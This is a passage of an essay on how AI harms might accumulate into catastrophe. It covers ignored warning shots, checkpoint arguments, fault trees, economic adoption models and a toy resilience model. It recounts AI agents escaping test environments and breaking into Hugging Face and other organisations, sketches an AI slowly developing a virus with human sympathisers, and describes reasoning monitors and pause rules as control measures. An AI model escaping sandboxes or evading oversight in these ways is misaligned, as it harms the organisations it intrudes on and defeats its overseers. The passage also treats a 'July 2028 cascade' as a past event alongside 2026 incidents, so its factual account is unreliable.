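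The 1988 worm was easier to learn from because it was an accident, its maker was in the United States, and investigators could establish his motives. By contrast, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and a deliberate attacker would have kept quiet. The essay therefore argues that people should treat accidents like these as a chance to learn, and build an AI equivalent of CERT before somebody uses agents this way on purpose.

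Time is the larger problem. The internet's basic weaknesses changed slowly enough that a lesson from 1988 was still useful in 1999. If a much more capable generation of AI arrived every year, 15 generations would pass in the time it took to build the response network, and each could fail in ways that rules written for earlier ones did not cover. The essay itself concedes that nobody will have most of two decades this time.

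### Whether incompetent agents would cause alarm in time

Unreliable AI might alarm people sooner than reliable AI would. Companies have a reason to give agents work slightly beyond what they do well, and customers and staff then see the mistakes. If an agent offers an illegal kickback to close a sale, people may think it has bad intentions, even if engineers think it chose a poor way to follow instructions. News of such failures could bring money for safety research and pressure for regulation before any AI could take control of anything. It could also reach AI company leaders through their families and friends.

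On this view, the incompetence that causes the early harms also protects against the later ones. But opinions can change for reasons other than AI becoming more capable. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* gives the example of Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about language models. He still doubted that the models were really intelligent, but became more worried after OpenAI and Microsoft released products quickly and pushed Google into doing the same.

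The hope that early failures will lead people to fix the problem depends on timing. A company could finish a dangerous system in private while the public was laughing at or complaining about a much weaker one. People could also see AI fail at a simple task, such as booking a flight, and conclude that it will never be dangerous. Others might defend AI more stubbornly because so many people attack it.

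Public alarm also needs a plan for turning it into policy. *Our current big stupid*, a post on an AI safety forum, considers what would happen if 40% of people came to believe that AI could take over, for instance because another 1% of the population lost their jobs every month. It argues that people who worry about AI have written a great deal about how AI behaves but very little about what governments should do with that much public support. Without a prepared plan, the most likely result is a law against whatever the latest scandal involved. A ban on AI companions for children might be a good law, but it would do nothing about the systems inside AI companies.

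### Warnings that people ignored

The record before July 2026 gives reasons to doubt that early failures lead people to fix the problem. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, reviews nine months of incidents that might have prompted action.

| When | What happened | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work in several intrusions | Front-page news, then a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing |
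| December 2025 to February 2026 | Somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records | Little press or political attention |
| April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages | Little attention; the disclosure was deep in a 244-page document |
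| July 2026 | The security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware attacker to run on AI from start to finish | Coverage in a few specialist outlets |
| July 2026 | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Letters from leaders of a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general within two weeks |

The Hugging Face intrusion in July drew a stronger reaction than the attacks on Mexico, though it did less damage. The attacks on Mexico exposed the records of taxpayers and domestic violence victims, while the intrusion reached a small set of internal data. The essay suggests that the intrusion got attention partly because it made a good story and partly because AI companies themselves said it mattered. It adds that OpenAI's model had found a previously unknown software flaw, which made the case more serious than some earlier ones.

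If the emphasis companies give an incident matters this much, they have considerable influence over which failures become warning shots. A company could report an incident honestly on page 180 of a technical document and expect it to draw no further attention.

People may also get used to failures. Suppose that the public reacts only to an incident at least twice as bad as the last one, and each incident is 50% worse than the one before. The public never reacts, even though the seventh incident is over 11 times as damaging as the first. Steady growth in damage is therefore less likely to cause alarm than a sudden jump of the same size. This is a concern for scenarios that begin with imperfect AI, because they mostly involve steady growth.

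Kendiukhov takes the doubt much further in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*. He objects that most takeover stories feature a brilliant AI because their writers assume that humanity will defend itself reasonably well. He instead imagines an AI that is slightly better than people at relevant work and has plainly bad goals. It slowly develops a dangerous virus with the help of human sympathisers, who document some of the research on blogs and forums. The people who notice have no power, and those in charge are busy or have heard from interested parties that the concern is exaggerated. In other examples, an official orders an AI company to turn off a safety filter because it hurts the country's competitiveness, and a company rejects a safety technique because it would add 2% to costs.

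He supports this with real cases. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has said he wrote a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" after a major incident, received a warning from human resources, and later lost his job. At Meta, an internal AI agent posted an answer without approval, and another employee followed its inaccurate advice. Staff could then see sensitive data they had no permission to view.

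These cases show that capable organisations can be careless, and that a warning can turn into a dispute about the person who gave it. They are weaker evidence about what governments would do after a disaster. The Meta exposure was temporary, and no one had died. Kendiukhov expects institutions to play down even deaths, which goes well beyond his examples.

One commenter on Kendiukhov's essay pointed out that low competence could also stop AI, because developing it depends on chip factories, research laboratories and working software. If bots were good at hacking but poor at writing secure code, the internet might fill with scams, and hidden weaknesses might spread through the software that AI researchers use. Most people would go back to paper, and factories would ship few chips. That would be a serious disaster, but it would also end the race to build something worse. Another commenter hoped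 for a near miss with severe damage, which might make organisations more careful. Kendiukhov shared that hope and thought that most futures in which humanity survives include something like it. He remains pessimistic overall because he expects humanity to fail at fairly easy institutional problems before it reaches the hard technical ones.

### The argument from checkpoints

In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a more hopeful argument that does not depend on people being frightened. They said a superintelligence could not eliminate people without first passing many points at which people could stop it. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres. To do without people, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, along with the supply chains that connect them. Robotics advances much more slowly than software, so automating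 all of this would take a long time, and each large step towards it would be a "natural checkpoint". Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another. Richards and colleagues think flawed AI is more likely than superintelligence to cause mass death by accident, and they would rather focus limited attention on such harms.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

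1. A superintelligence can threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include the decision to build it, the handover of the resources it runs on, the full automation of the economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

It follows that people can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions at these points.

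Swoboda and colleagues accept that choices matter but doubt that the later checkpoints would stop a superintelligence, which by definition would be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It might earn money on financial markets, break into weapons facilities, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. It might also be so deeply embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. In the blackout example, this last problem arises without superintelligence, because the companies had already lost the staff who could run the grid without their system.

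The checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. The danger is hard to recognise because models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for examining a model's internal workings can give plausible but misleading results. Agreeing to stop may be even harder. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading company paused.

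Since then, OpenAI has paused some of its training after its own agents escaped. This gives some support to the idea of warning shots, since a company may respond to a failure in its own systems when it would not respond to a letter. But only one company paused, and only temporarily, while the checkpoint argument depends on every company capable of building the dangerous system stopping.

The argument's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. It establishes that people would be able to act, not that they would. Suppose there are five checkpoints and a 50% chance that people act at each. If the chances are independent, all five fail only about 3% of the time. Now suppose that one background condition, such as competition between countries, affects every decision. Half the time competition is mild and people act at each checkpoint with a probability of 90%. The other half it is fierce and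 the probability is 10%. The average for each checkpoint is still 50%, but the chance that all five fail is now:

0.5 × 0.1⁵ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.30

Adding checkpoints of the same kind helps much less in the second case. A new checkpoint helps more if it depends on different people, such as judges who do not have to worry about a foreign rival.

Some of the scenarios described earlier also offer few obvious points at which to intervene. In Bales's scenario of systemic loss of control, companies and governments hand over one decision after another, and each handover looks sensible, unlike giving an AI the nuclear codes. If earlier crises have exhausted the institutions that should intervene, they may fail to act even at an obvious point.

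### Whether safety measures make the final failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that if AI is bound to fail, preventing an early failure may only ensure that it fails later, when it is more powerful. Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk would mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

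For AI, the argument has four premises:

1. **Certain failure:** a safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting worse:** the more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one expects the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** one expects AI to be more powerful at its first failure with safety measures than without them.
4. **Common decency:** if one expects an action to make things go worse, one should not do it.

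Together, the premises imply that people should not provide AI safety measures. The three philosophers know how implausible this sounds. They present it as a puzzle in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. They define a "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so nothing that happened to Hugging Face would count.

Suppose a first failure would kill 10,000 people if it happened this year, and that this number doubles every year. Without safety measures, the failure happens in two years and kills 40,000 people. With them, it happens in six years and kills 640,000. If failure was certain from the start, the delay saved nobody.

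The third premise is plausible for AI because companies tend to give safer systems riskier work, as the insurance firm did when its model became more accurate. The argument does not apply to every precaution, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply and argue against each.

**Optimism** is the view that failure is not certain. Expecting fewer accidents does not help, because if accidents are rarer, the disaster comes later and is worse. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. In the example above, where the damage doubles every year, the yearly chance of failure would have to fall by more than half every year just to reduce the expected damage.

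Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep pace with the growing danger from AI. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, which limits its reliability. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the board, while causing damage takes no such precision. If AI is used to improve safety, safety might match the danger on average, but even strong safety measures could lapse briefly, with disastrous results if the danger is also great.

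These points support the idea that some risk of failure can't be removed. If that risk is 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. So the first premise is close to true only if people keep running powerful AI for a very long time. The second premise also requires AI to keep getting more powerful. Unlike a climber who is certain to fall, people could stop at a level of capability they can manage. Cappelen and colleagues leave it to others to explore the reply that people will choose not to build extremely powerful AI, and they mention a ban on some kinds of research as a possible consequence of their argument. Someone who accepted all of their worries would have a stronger case for stopping the development of more powerful AI than for holding back safety measures.

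**Mitigation** accepts that AI will fail and tries to limit the damage. The philosophers reply that mitigation measures depend on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is harder than causing it and impossible when people have died. They add that mitigation may change when failures happen, and that a wider spread of possible dates can be worse even if the average date stays the same. In the example, a failure that is certain to come in year 4 kills 160,000 people. If it is equally likely to come in year 2 or year 6, the expected death toll is 340,000.

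But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea even if the climber went higher, because handles would help her avoid falling and let her slow a fall. Many measures that limit cascades are like handles. A circuit breaker or an isolated network reduces the damage from a failure whenever it comes, and requiring a person to approve a system's actions also makes failure less likely. The argument is strongest against measures that only postpone failure, such as training that suppresses visible misbehaviour without removing its cause.

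**Holism** is the view that we should consider everything that follows the first failure as well as the failure itself. One version holds that people learn from failures, and another that AI's benefits could outweigh a final disaster. A third uses the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If nobody can save the town or the city, saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but saving it is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues treat holism as a challenge to the comparison premise. It seems to work better as a challenge to the second premise, since a holist can agree that safety measures delay the first failure but deny that a later first failure makes the world worse overall.

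They reply to the village example that no one can be sure an AI catastrophe is inevitable, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. On learning, they reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse, so repeating the climb changes nothing. This is their weakest reply, because learning would make the second climb different from the first. Their additional point that people may learn too slowly to keep up is stronger.

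An early failure reduces the total harm only if it stops people from continuing or teaches them something. A broken ankle ends a climb, but AI developers might resume work within weeks of an accident without learning from it. Withholding safety measures would then add an early disaster without preventing the later one, as in the village example. The incidents that drew little reaction before July 2026 suggest that this could happen. If people do learn readily, they can learn from near misses, deliberate tests and much smaller accidents, without leaving anyone unprotected. The argument against safety measures is therefore strongest in the narrow case where only a disaster that kills thousands would change people's minds, and would do so reliably.

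### What changed after the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion gave people an unusually clear chance to learn, because it did limited harm and OpenAI, the company responsible, investigated it in detail. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop and report when a task seems broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

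One company's failure prompted others to look for similar problems within weeks, without a law requiring them to. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that Anthropic reviewed its records and found three cases in which its own models had left a test environment and broken into other organisations' systems. Meta disclosed a case on 6 August.

But the first responses differed greatly in how much they bound anybody:

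| Response | What it changed | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Stopped some work temporarily | OpenAI |
| Its monitoring and 30-minute rules | Changed how staff run tests and training | OpenAI |
| More isolated test environments | Rebuilt part of the infrastructure | OpenAI, though somebody would have to remove the controls |
| The METR and Redwood investigation | Gave outsiders access to one incident for six days | OpenAI could refuse access next time |
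| Letters from the House subcommittee leaders and the attorneys general | Demanded a briefing and the preservation of evidence | The letters set no rule about how companies train or test AI |

OpenAI's measures can still be good even though they are voluntary. They address several of the causes it identified, including the training, and so go further than its repair in early July. The more isolated test environments may also stay in place, because keeping them takes less effort than rebuilding the old ones.

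Competition is the main reason to expect voluntary rules to weaken. OpenAI says that its new work has come at significant cost and has delayed its research. A rival that works without such rules gains time, just as the insurer that adopted AI gained customers, and OpenAI's managers will know this when they face deadlines. A legal requirement would place the same burden on every company it covers.

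Disclosure also depends on companies' goodwill. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much about the incident or let outside researchers in. The public learned a great deal from those researchers' 91-page report that it would not otherwise have known. Another company could see the coverage and the letters from 15 attorneys general and decide to say less about its own agents.

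## How the paths are modelled and given numbers

Companies decide how much to disclose about their agents, so the data for calculating these risks is patchy. Most researchers have therefore modelled which events would have to combine to cause harm, without assigning probabilities. Economists do use numbers, but they treat the harm as a single disaster that either happens or doesn't.

### Fault trees and influence diagrams

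A fault tree starts from the outcome people want to avoid, the "top event", and works backwards through the failures that could produce it. The failures are joined by AND gates, where all of them must happen, and OR gates, where at least one must.

Suppose the top event is a blackout that lasts for weeks, which requires a power shortage AND slow repairs. A shortage requires a cold spell (10% a year) AND bad forecasts when it comes (50%), so its probability is 5%. Repairs are slow if the companies lack engineers (40%) OR spare parts (20%):

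1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52%

If these failures are independent, the chance of a long blackout is 0.05 × 0.52, or 2.6% a year. But the decision to rely on AI caused both the bad forecasts and the lack of engineers. If forecasts go badly wrong only at companies that have laid off their engineers, repairs are slow after every resulting power shortage, and the chance of a long blackout rises to 5% a year.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree called ASI-PATH. Its top event is a catastrophe caused by an AI that improves itself until it can dominate the world. Six conditions are joined by an AND gate below that event, so removing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. A tree for early harms would need different conditions, and the right-hand column shows one way to rebuild the tree.

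| Condition in ASI-PATH | Counterpart for early harms |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | None, because imperfect AI already exists |
| Someone builds an AI that can start improving itself | Organisations put unreliable AI to work |
| Containment fails | Errors spread faster than people can stop them |
| Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail | Developers and users fail to catch errors or prevent misuse |
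| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None in most cases, because the harm need not come from the AI's goals |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | Laws and lawsuits do not deter the people who use it |

The new tree would also need conditions that ASI-PATH lacks, such as a failure to repair the damage before the next harm occurs. The top event would change too. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its future is not in itself a catastrophe. Bales counts such a loss among his three possible outcomes of a polycrisis, so a tree for his model could not use that assumption.

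ASI-PATH combines the fault tree with an influence diagram, in which arrows run from decisions to the events they affect. One decision is whether to set up boards that review risky research. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from the boards to each way of building the AI, because a board might stop a large, dedicated project but miss an AI that emerges from existing networks. The diagram helps people see where a safety measure would act and which paths it would leave open.

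The model contains no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum considered many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They were also unsure about some of the gates, which they labelled "AND/OR?". The choice of gate can matter more than the exact probabilities. Suppose two safeguards each fail 20% of the time, independently. If either one is enough to prevent the harm, the harm happens only when both fail, which has a 4% chance. If both are needed, the harm happens when at least one fails, which has a 36% chance.

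A harder problem for early harms is that fault trees contain no loops, so they can't show damage that makes more of the same damage likely. An analyst could draw a copy of the tree for each year and let one year's damage change the next year's probabilities. But a tree of 20 events would grow to 200 over a decade, and someone would have to estimate how each year's events affect later ones.

### Pathways from hazard to harm

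In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) works forwards from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to its consequences. Chin turns a scenario from earlier research into a flow chart that shows where people could intervene. In the biological example, the hazard is an AI model that can help design pathogens, the event is the release of such a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

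Chin applies the method to six risks, including "gradual loss of control". For that risk, the hazard is AI with general abilities, the event is AI replacing human workers, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Chin expects the hazard itself to be difficult to act against because most people want capable AI. Most of the effort would have to go into managing how society adopts AI and supporting people who lose their income. The same applies to imperfect AI, since the electricity companies in the blackout example wanted their forecasting system.

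The format suits sudden harms better than accumulated ones. Chin finds no single triggering event for environmental damage, and writes that any event could trigger war between rival states. Chin describes gradual loss of control as "non-linear", meaning it involves feedback and knock-on effects, but the example path runs in a straight line from widespread use of AI, to job losses, to people being unable to afford basic needs.

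Chin uses the 2010 flash crash as a historical parallel for gradual loss of control, because markets took years to adopt high-speed trading and then collapsed within minutes. The crash shows that slow adoption can end in sudden failure, but markets rebounded in less than half an hour, so it is a poor guide to whether people could lose control permanently.

Chin models one scenario for each risk and gives no probabilities or measures of severity. The flow charts can help a regulator find places to act, but not decide which of the six risks deserves the most money.

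### Failure-mode analysis

In failure mode analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a machine could break, then score each one for severity, frequency and ease of detection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies this method to AI without the scores. It breaks each path into steps and examines what could block each step. Its main rule is that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. For example, the Hugging Face intrusion is strong evidence that AI agents can break into another organisation, but no evidence that a country would fail to recover from a larger attack.

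The paper also separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that its effects are permanent:

existential risk = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

If the three probabilities on the right were 10%, 10% and 1%, the total would be 2%. The last term covers cases in which people gradually lose control and never regain it, although no disaster occurs. Leaving it out would mean assuming that such cases are impossible.

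The formula also shows how people could misjudge a safety measure. Suppose the 10% chance of catastrophe is made up of a 9% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 1% chance of a permanent one. A safety measure cuts the first to 1% and the second to 0.8%. If a catastrophe still happens, the chance that it is permanent is now 44%, up from 10%. The measure may therefore seem to have made things worse, even though it has made a permanent catastrophe less likely.

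This method produces a list of assumptions to test, but no estimate of the total risk. The paper recommends measuring narrower probabilities, such as the chance that people detect a specified kind of dangerous behaviour in time, or that a service recovers after a specified disruption. A detection would count only if people could still respond, so OpenAI's detection of the Hugging Face intrusion would not count because it came six days after the attack had ended.

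### Multiplying the steps

Like the July 2028 cascade, a path to catastrophe with five independent steps at 50% each has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵, or 0.03125). If there are ten such paths, all independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 0.03125)¹⁰ ≈ 27%

But the steps and the paths are probably not independent, and both figures can change greatly as a result.

| Assumption | One path | At least one of ten |
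|---|---|---|
| All steps and paths are independent | 3% | 27% |
| Society is fragile half the time, which makes every step 80% likely; otherwise every step is 20% likely | 16% | 49% |
| People learn from the first harm, which is 50% likely, so each later step is only 30% likely | 0.4% | 4% |
| The steps are independent, but all ten paths are versions of the same story | 3% | 3% |

In the fragile-society case, as with the checkpoints, the average chance of each step is still 50%. If a survey asked experts about each step separately and multiplied their answers, it would put the chance of a path at 3%, when the true figure is 16%. Treating the ten paths as independent, at 16% each, would overestimate the total as 83% instead of 49%, because fragility makes all the paths likely at the same times.

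The result is much lower in the case where people learn from the first harm, so it depends heavily on whether early harms weaken a society or make it better prepared. The historical evidence described earlier supports both.

Paths can also share an unstated step. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming, often implicitly, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. Suppose uninterrupted progress is one of the five steps in every path and has a 50% chance. The chance that at least one path occurs then can't exceed 50%, however many paths there are. With 100 paths it would be just under 50%, compared with 96% if the paths shared no steps.

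The number of steps is partly the modeller's choice. Someone who splits each of the five steps in two and gives each half a 50% chance will get 0.1% for the same path. Each half should be more likely than the original 50% step, at about 71% if the two halves are independent. A long chain of moderate probabilities is therefore a reason to check how the steps were chosen before concluding that the risk is small.

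### Economic models of adoption

Economists have asked how fast a society should adopt AI while it is still learning how harmful AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer.

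In simplified form, a sector should switch when:

yearly gain > P(technology is dangerous) × yearly chance of disaster if it is × P(sector cannot switch back) × loss if it cannot

In their worked example, the first three numbers on the right start at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5%. A sector that would lose $10 billion if it got stuck should then switch only if the yearly gain exceeds $50 million. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20% falls to about 8%, and the required gain falls to about $21 million. A firm that counts only a tenth of the loss would switch at the start for a yearly gain of just over $5 million. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms, like the insurance firm, tend to adopt too fast because they count only part of the loss.

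Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, it is best for society to take about 40 years to adopt it fully. If it grows by 3.8%, the best path takes almost 60 years. Adoption is slower for the faster-growing technology because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Society also loses little in the long run by waiting if the eventual gains are very large.

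These figures depend on inputs that nobody knows well. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts (about 10%) to allow for less extreme disasters. They acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that their model needs the size of the damage in advance, or at least a way to estimate it, and doesn't include learning about that size.

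They also assume that society learns about the danger just by waiting. In the model in Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), people instead learn about harm by using the technology. The more widely they use AI in the first of two periods, the more likely they are to find out before the second whether it is harmful.

Suppose an AI system brings $100 million of benefits a year and has a 35% chance of also causing $300 million of damage a year. Using it everywhere reveals for certain whether it is harmful. Using it in half the possible places costs and earns half as much, and reveals any harm half the time. Ignoring the discount for later benefits, the expected results over two years are:

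| Use in the first year | Can people stop afterwards? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing to stop | $0 |
| Everywhere | Yes | $60 million gain |
| Everywhere | No | $10 million loss |
| In half the places | No | $10 million gain |

Using the system everywhere has an expected loss of $5 million in the first year. If people can stop using it, the loss is worth accepting, because there is a 65% chance that the system proves safe and earns $100 million in the second year. If they can't stop, a harmful system keeps doing damage, so a limited trial is better. If a trial in half the places shows no sign of harm, the chance that the system is harmful falls from 35% to 21%, which is low enough to justify using it everywhere.

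Gans's model gives some support to the hope that early failures help people correct course, but only if people notice the harm and can reverse their decision. Robodebt's critics identified its main fault early, but the scheme still ran for years. In the blackout example, the electricity companies could not easily reverse their decision because their engineers had left.

Gans also points out that laboratory tests can find a technology's direct effects but miss those that appear only when many people change their behaviour. Many accumulated harms are of the second kind. A trial in one school could show whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not what happens to a country's newspapers when most people get their news from chatbots.

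Governments may not know which kind of learning about a technology's dangers applies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites Koh and Sanguanmoo, who find that a speed limit that adapts to new evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee across different kinds of learning.

In both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's model, harm makes people worse off but no less able to respond to the next harm. This limits what the models can show about accumulative paths.

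### A small model of resilience

The following model adds that effect. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let x be a society's resilience, from 0 (it can repair nothing) to 1 (it is undamaged), and let h be the harm that AI does to resilience each year:

yearly change in x = 0.25x(1 − x) − h

The first term, repair, depends on 1 − x because an undamaged society has nothing to repair, and on x because repair requires working institutions, trained staff and public trust. Repair is therefore slow when there is little damage or little capacity left to fix it, and fastest at x = 0.5, where the term is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

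At h = 0.05, repair equals harm at two levels of resilience, about 0.72 and 0.28. The higher level is stable. If resilience rises above it, harm exceeds repair and brings it back down, and if resilience falls a little below it, repair exceeds harm and brings it back up. The lower level is a tipping point, below which harm exceeds repair and resilience falls to zero, even though the yearly harm has not changed.

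If h is above 0.0625, harm exceeds repair at every level of resilience, so no steady level exists and society eventually collapses.

| Yearly harm (h) | Resilience settles at | It collapses if something pushes it below | Time to recover from half of a small setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 3 years |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 6 years |
| 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 14 years |

This gives Kasirzadeh's hypothesis a precise form. At h = 0.01, only a shock that destroyed almost all of a society's resilience would cause collapse. At h = 0.06, a shock that cut resilience by a little over 0.2 would be enough. The last column shows that recovery slows sharply as h approaches its limit, which supports the idea that slower recovery could be a warning sign.

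The threshold comes from the assumption that repair depends on resilience. If repair were 0.25(1 − x), so that a badly damaged society could still repair itself at full speed, resilience would settle at 1 − 4h, which is 0.80 at h = 0.05 and 0.72 at h = 0.07. It would fall steadily as harm grew, with no sudden collapse until harm was far greater. The risk of sudden collapse therefore depends on how much repair relies on the things that AI damages. A country that can call on engineers or money from abroad is closer to the version without a threshold.

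Crossing the limit need not make collapse inevitable. If h rises from 0.05 to 0.07, resilience takes about 50 years to fall from 0.72 to zero. It stays above 0.28 for the first 42 years, so cutting harm back to 0.05 in that time would still allow a recovery. But observers could easily mistake the decline for a stable new level, because resilience spends about 24 years between 0.6 and 0.4, falling by 0.01 a year or less.

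People could also learn to repair damage faster. If the 0.25 rose to 0.30, the limit on harm would rise from 0.0625 to 0.075, and a society facing h = 0.07 would settle at about 0.63 instead of collapsing.

Collapse is permanent in the model only because the equation allows no repair at x = 0, so the model can't show whether a real society would rebuild. It also uses one number for a whole society, though a country may have strong hospitals and weak courts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that weakness in one area can create or worsen vulnerabilities in others, and a single number would hide this.

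Several published models of how people think and learn alongside AI contain similar thresholds. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems stays high up to a critical level of AI use and collapses above it. Private decision-makers in the model adopt more AI than is best for society because they count only part of the value of that ability. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a stable state disappears when the machine's capacity passes a critical value, and the way the system recovers from small disturbances changes before then.

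*The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits its model partly to real data, the fall in average mathematics scores in wealthy countries between 2003 and 2022. But almost all of that fall came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and other causes, such as school closures during Covid, affected it too. Matching the fall therefore doesn't show that the model has its cause right. The simulations are also very sensitive to one input. With the input at 0.85, human ability declines gradually to about 0.55, while at 0.90 it quickly collapses to about 0.10.

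### What it would take to measure harm and repair

Measuring resilience alone would not show how close a society is to the limit. In the illustrative model, a steady level of 0.72 could result from yearly harm of 0.05 with a repair rate of 0.25, or from yearly harm of 0.10 with a repair rate of 0.50. To tell these cases apart, researchers would also need to know how quickly society recovers from setbacks, because recovery would be twice as fast in the second case.

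Even small measurement errors would matter. If the true level were 0.72 but a survey could place it only between 0.62 and 0.82, harm could be anywhere from 6% to 41% below the level that causes collapse. A government might treat a 6% margin as an emergency but see no urgency at 41%.

The first step is to decide what to measure. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) divides resilience into coping with a disruption in the short term, adapting to future ones, and changing the system itself. In the model, coping roughly corresponds to x, and adaptation would raise the repair rate. Changing the system could remove the threshold, for example by giving hospitals a source of emergency staff that doesn't depend on local budgets.

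Researchers could then follow comparable services, such as hospitals or electricity companies, before and after they adopt AI. For each disruption, they would record the size of the damage, how much of it remained after one year and after five, and whether the service had fewer staff or less money for the next disruption. Comparing these services with ones that did not adopt AI would show how much of the change came from other causes.

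Incident databases were not built for this purpose. Apart from the gaps in coverage described earlier, they lack information that the model needs:

- A common measure of damage, so that researchers could add up a wrongful arrest and a data leak, or at least compare them.
- The time that victims and organisations took to recover, and whether they ever did.
- Links between incidents, such as a hospital that handled a cyberattack badly because an earlier AI failure had used up its budget.
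- The harm that would have happened without AI.

The first and last of these would help estimate h, and the other two would show how well repair works and whether one harm weakens the response to the next.

Benchmark scores can't supply the missing estimates of h either. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that what matters to users is how reliable a model is at their particular task, not its average accuracy. People may give the model work it does badly and keep work it does well. The amount of harm could therefore differ greatly for the same average score.

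AI companies' safety rules have also tended not to measure accumulated harm. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, which defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage "directly caused by an AI model". Several models that each passed the company's tests could still do that much damage together, and the definition would not cover a model that contributed indirectly, for example by worsening a conflict. She suggests simulating how models interact but warns against relying on simulations alone, since their results may not carry over to the real world.

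### Published estimates

No published estimate appears to give the accumulative pathway its own probability. Kasirzadeh's original paper compares the decisive and accumulative pathways on a graph, but the curves are schematic and the time axis has no specific units. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the critical threshold to future work, which she thinks should use past trends and expert judgment and revise the threshold as AI and society change.

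Many AI researchers give a figure for "P(doom)", their personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie note that there is no standard way to calculate it, and that people use "doom" to cover extinction, a permanent loss of human control and the collapse of civilisation. Someone who answers 10% may be thinking only of a sudden takeover, or may have included a slow decline. Readers can't work out afterwards how much of the figure belongs to the accumulative pathway.

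MIT's survey of experts comes closer, but its separate figures for 24 risks can't show how the risks interact. A better survey would include questions about pairs of events. For example, experts could estimate how likely a hospital system is to recover from a major cyberattack within a month, and then how likely it would be if AI had already replaced a third of its staff. The difference would be an estimate of the interaction that the accumulative hypothesis depends on, and researchers could later check the experts' answers against hospitals' records.

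## How these scenarios compare with other accounts of the transition

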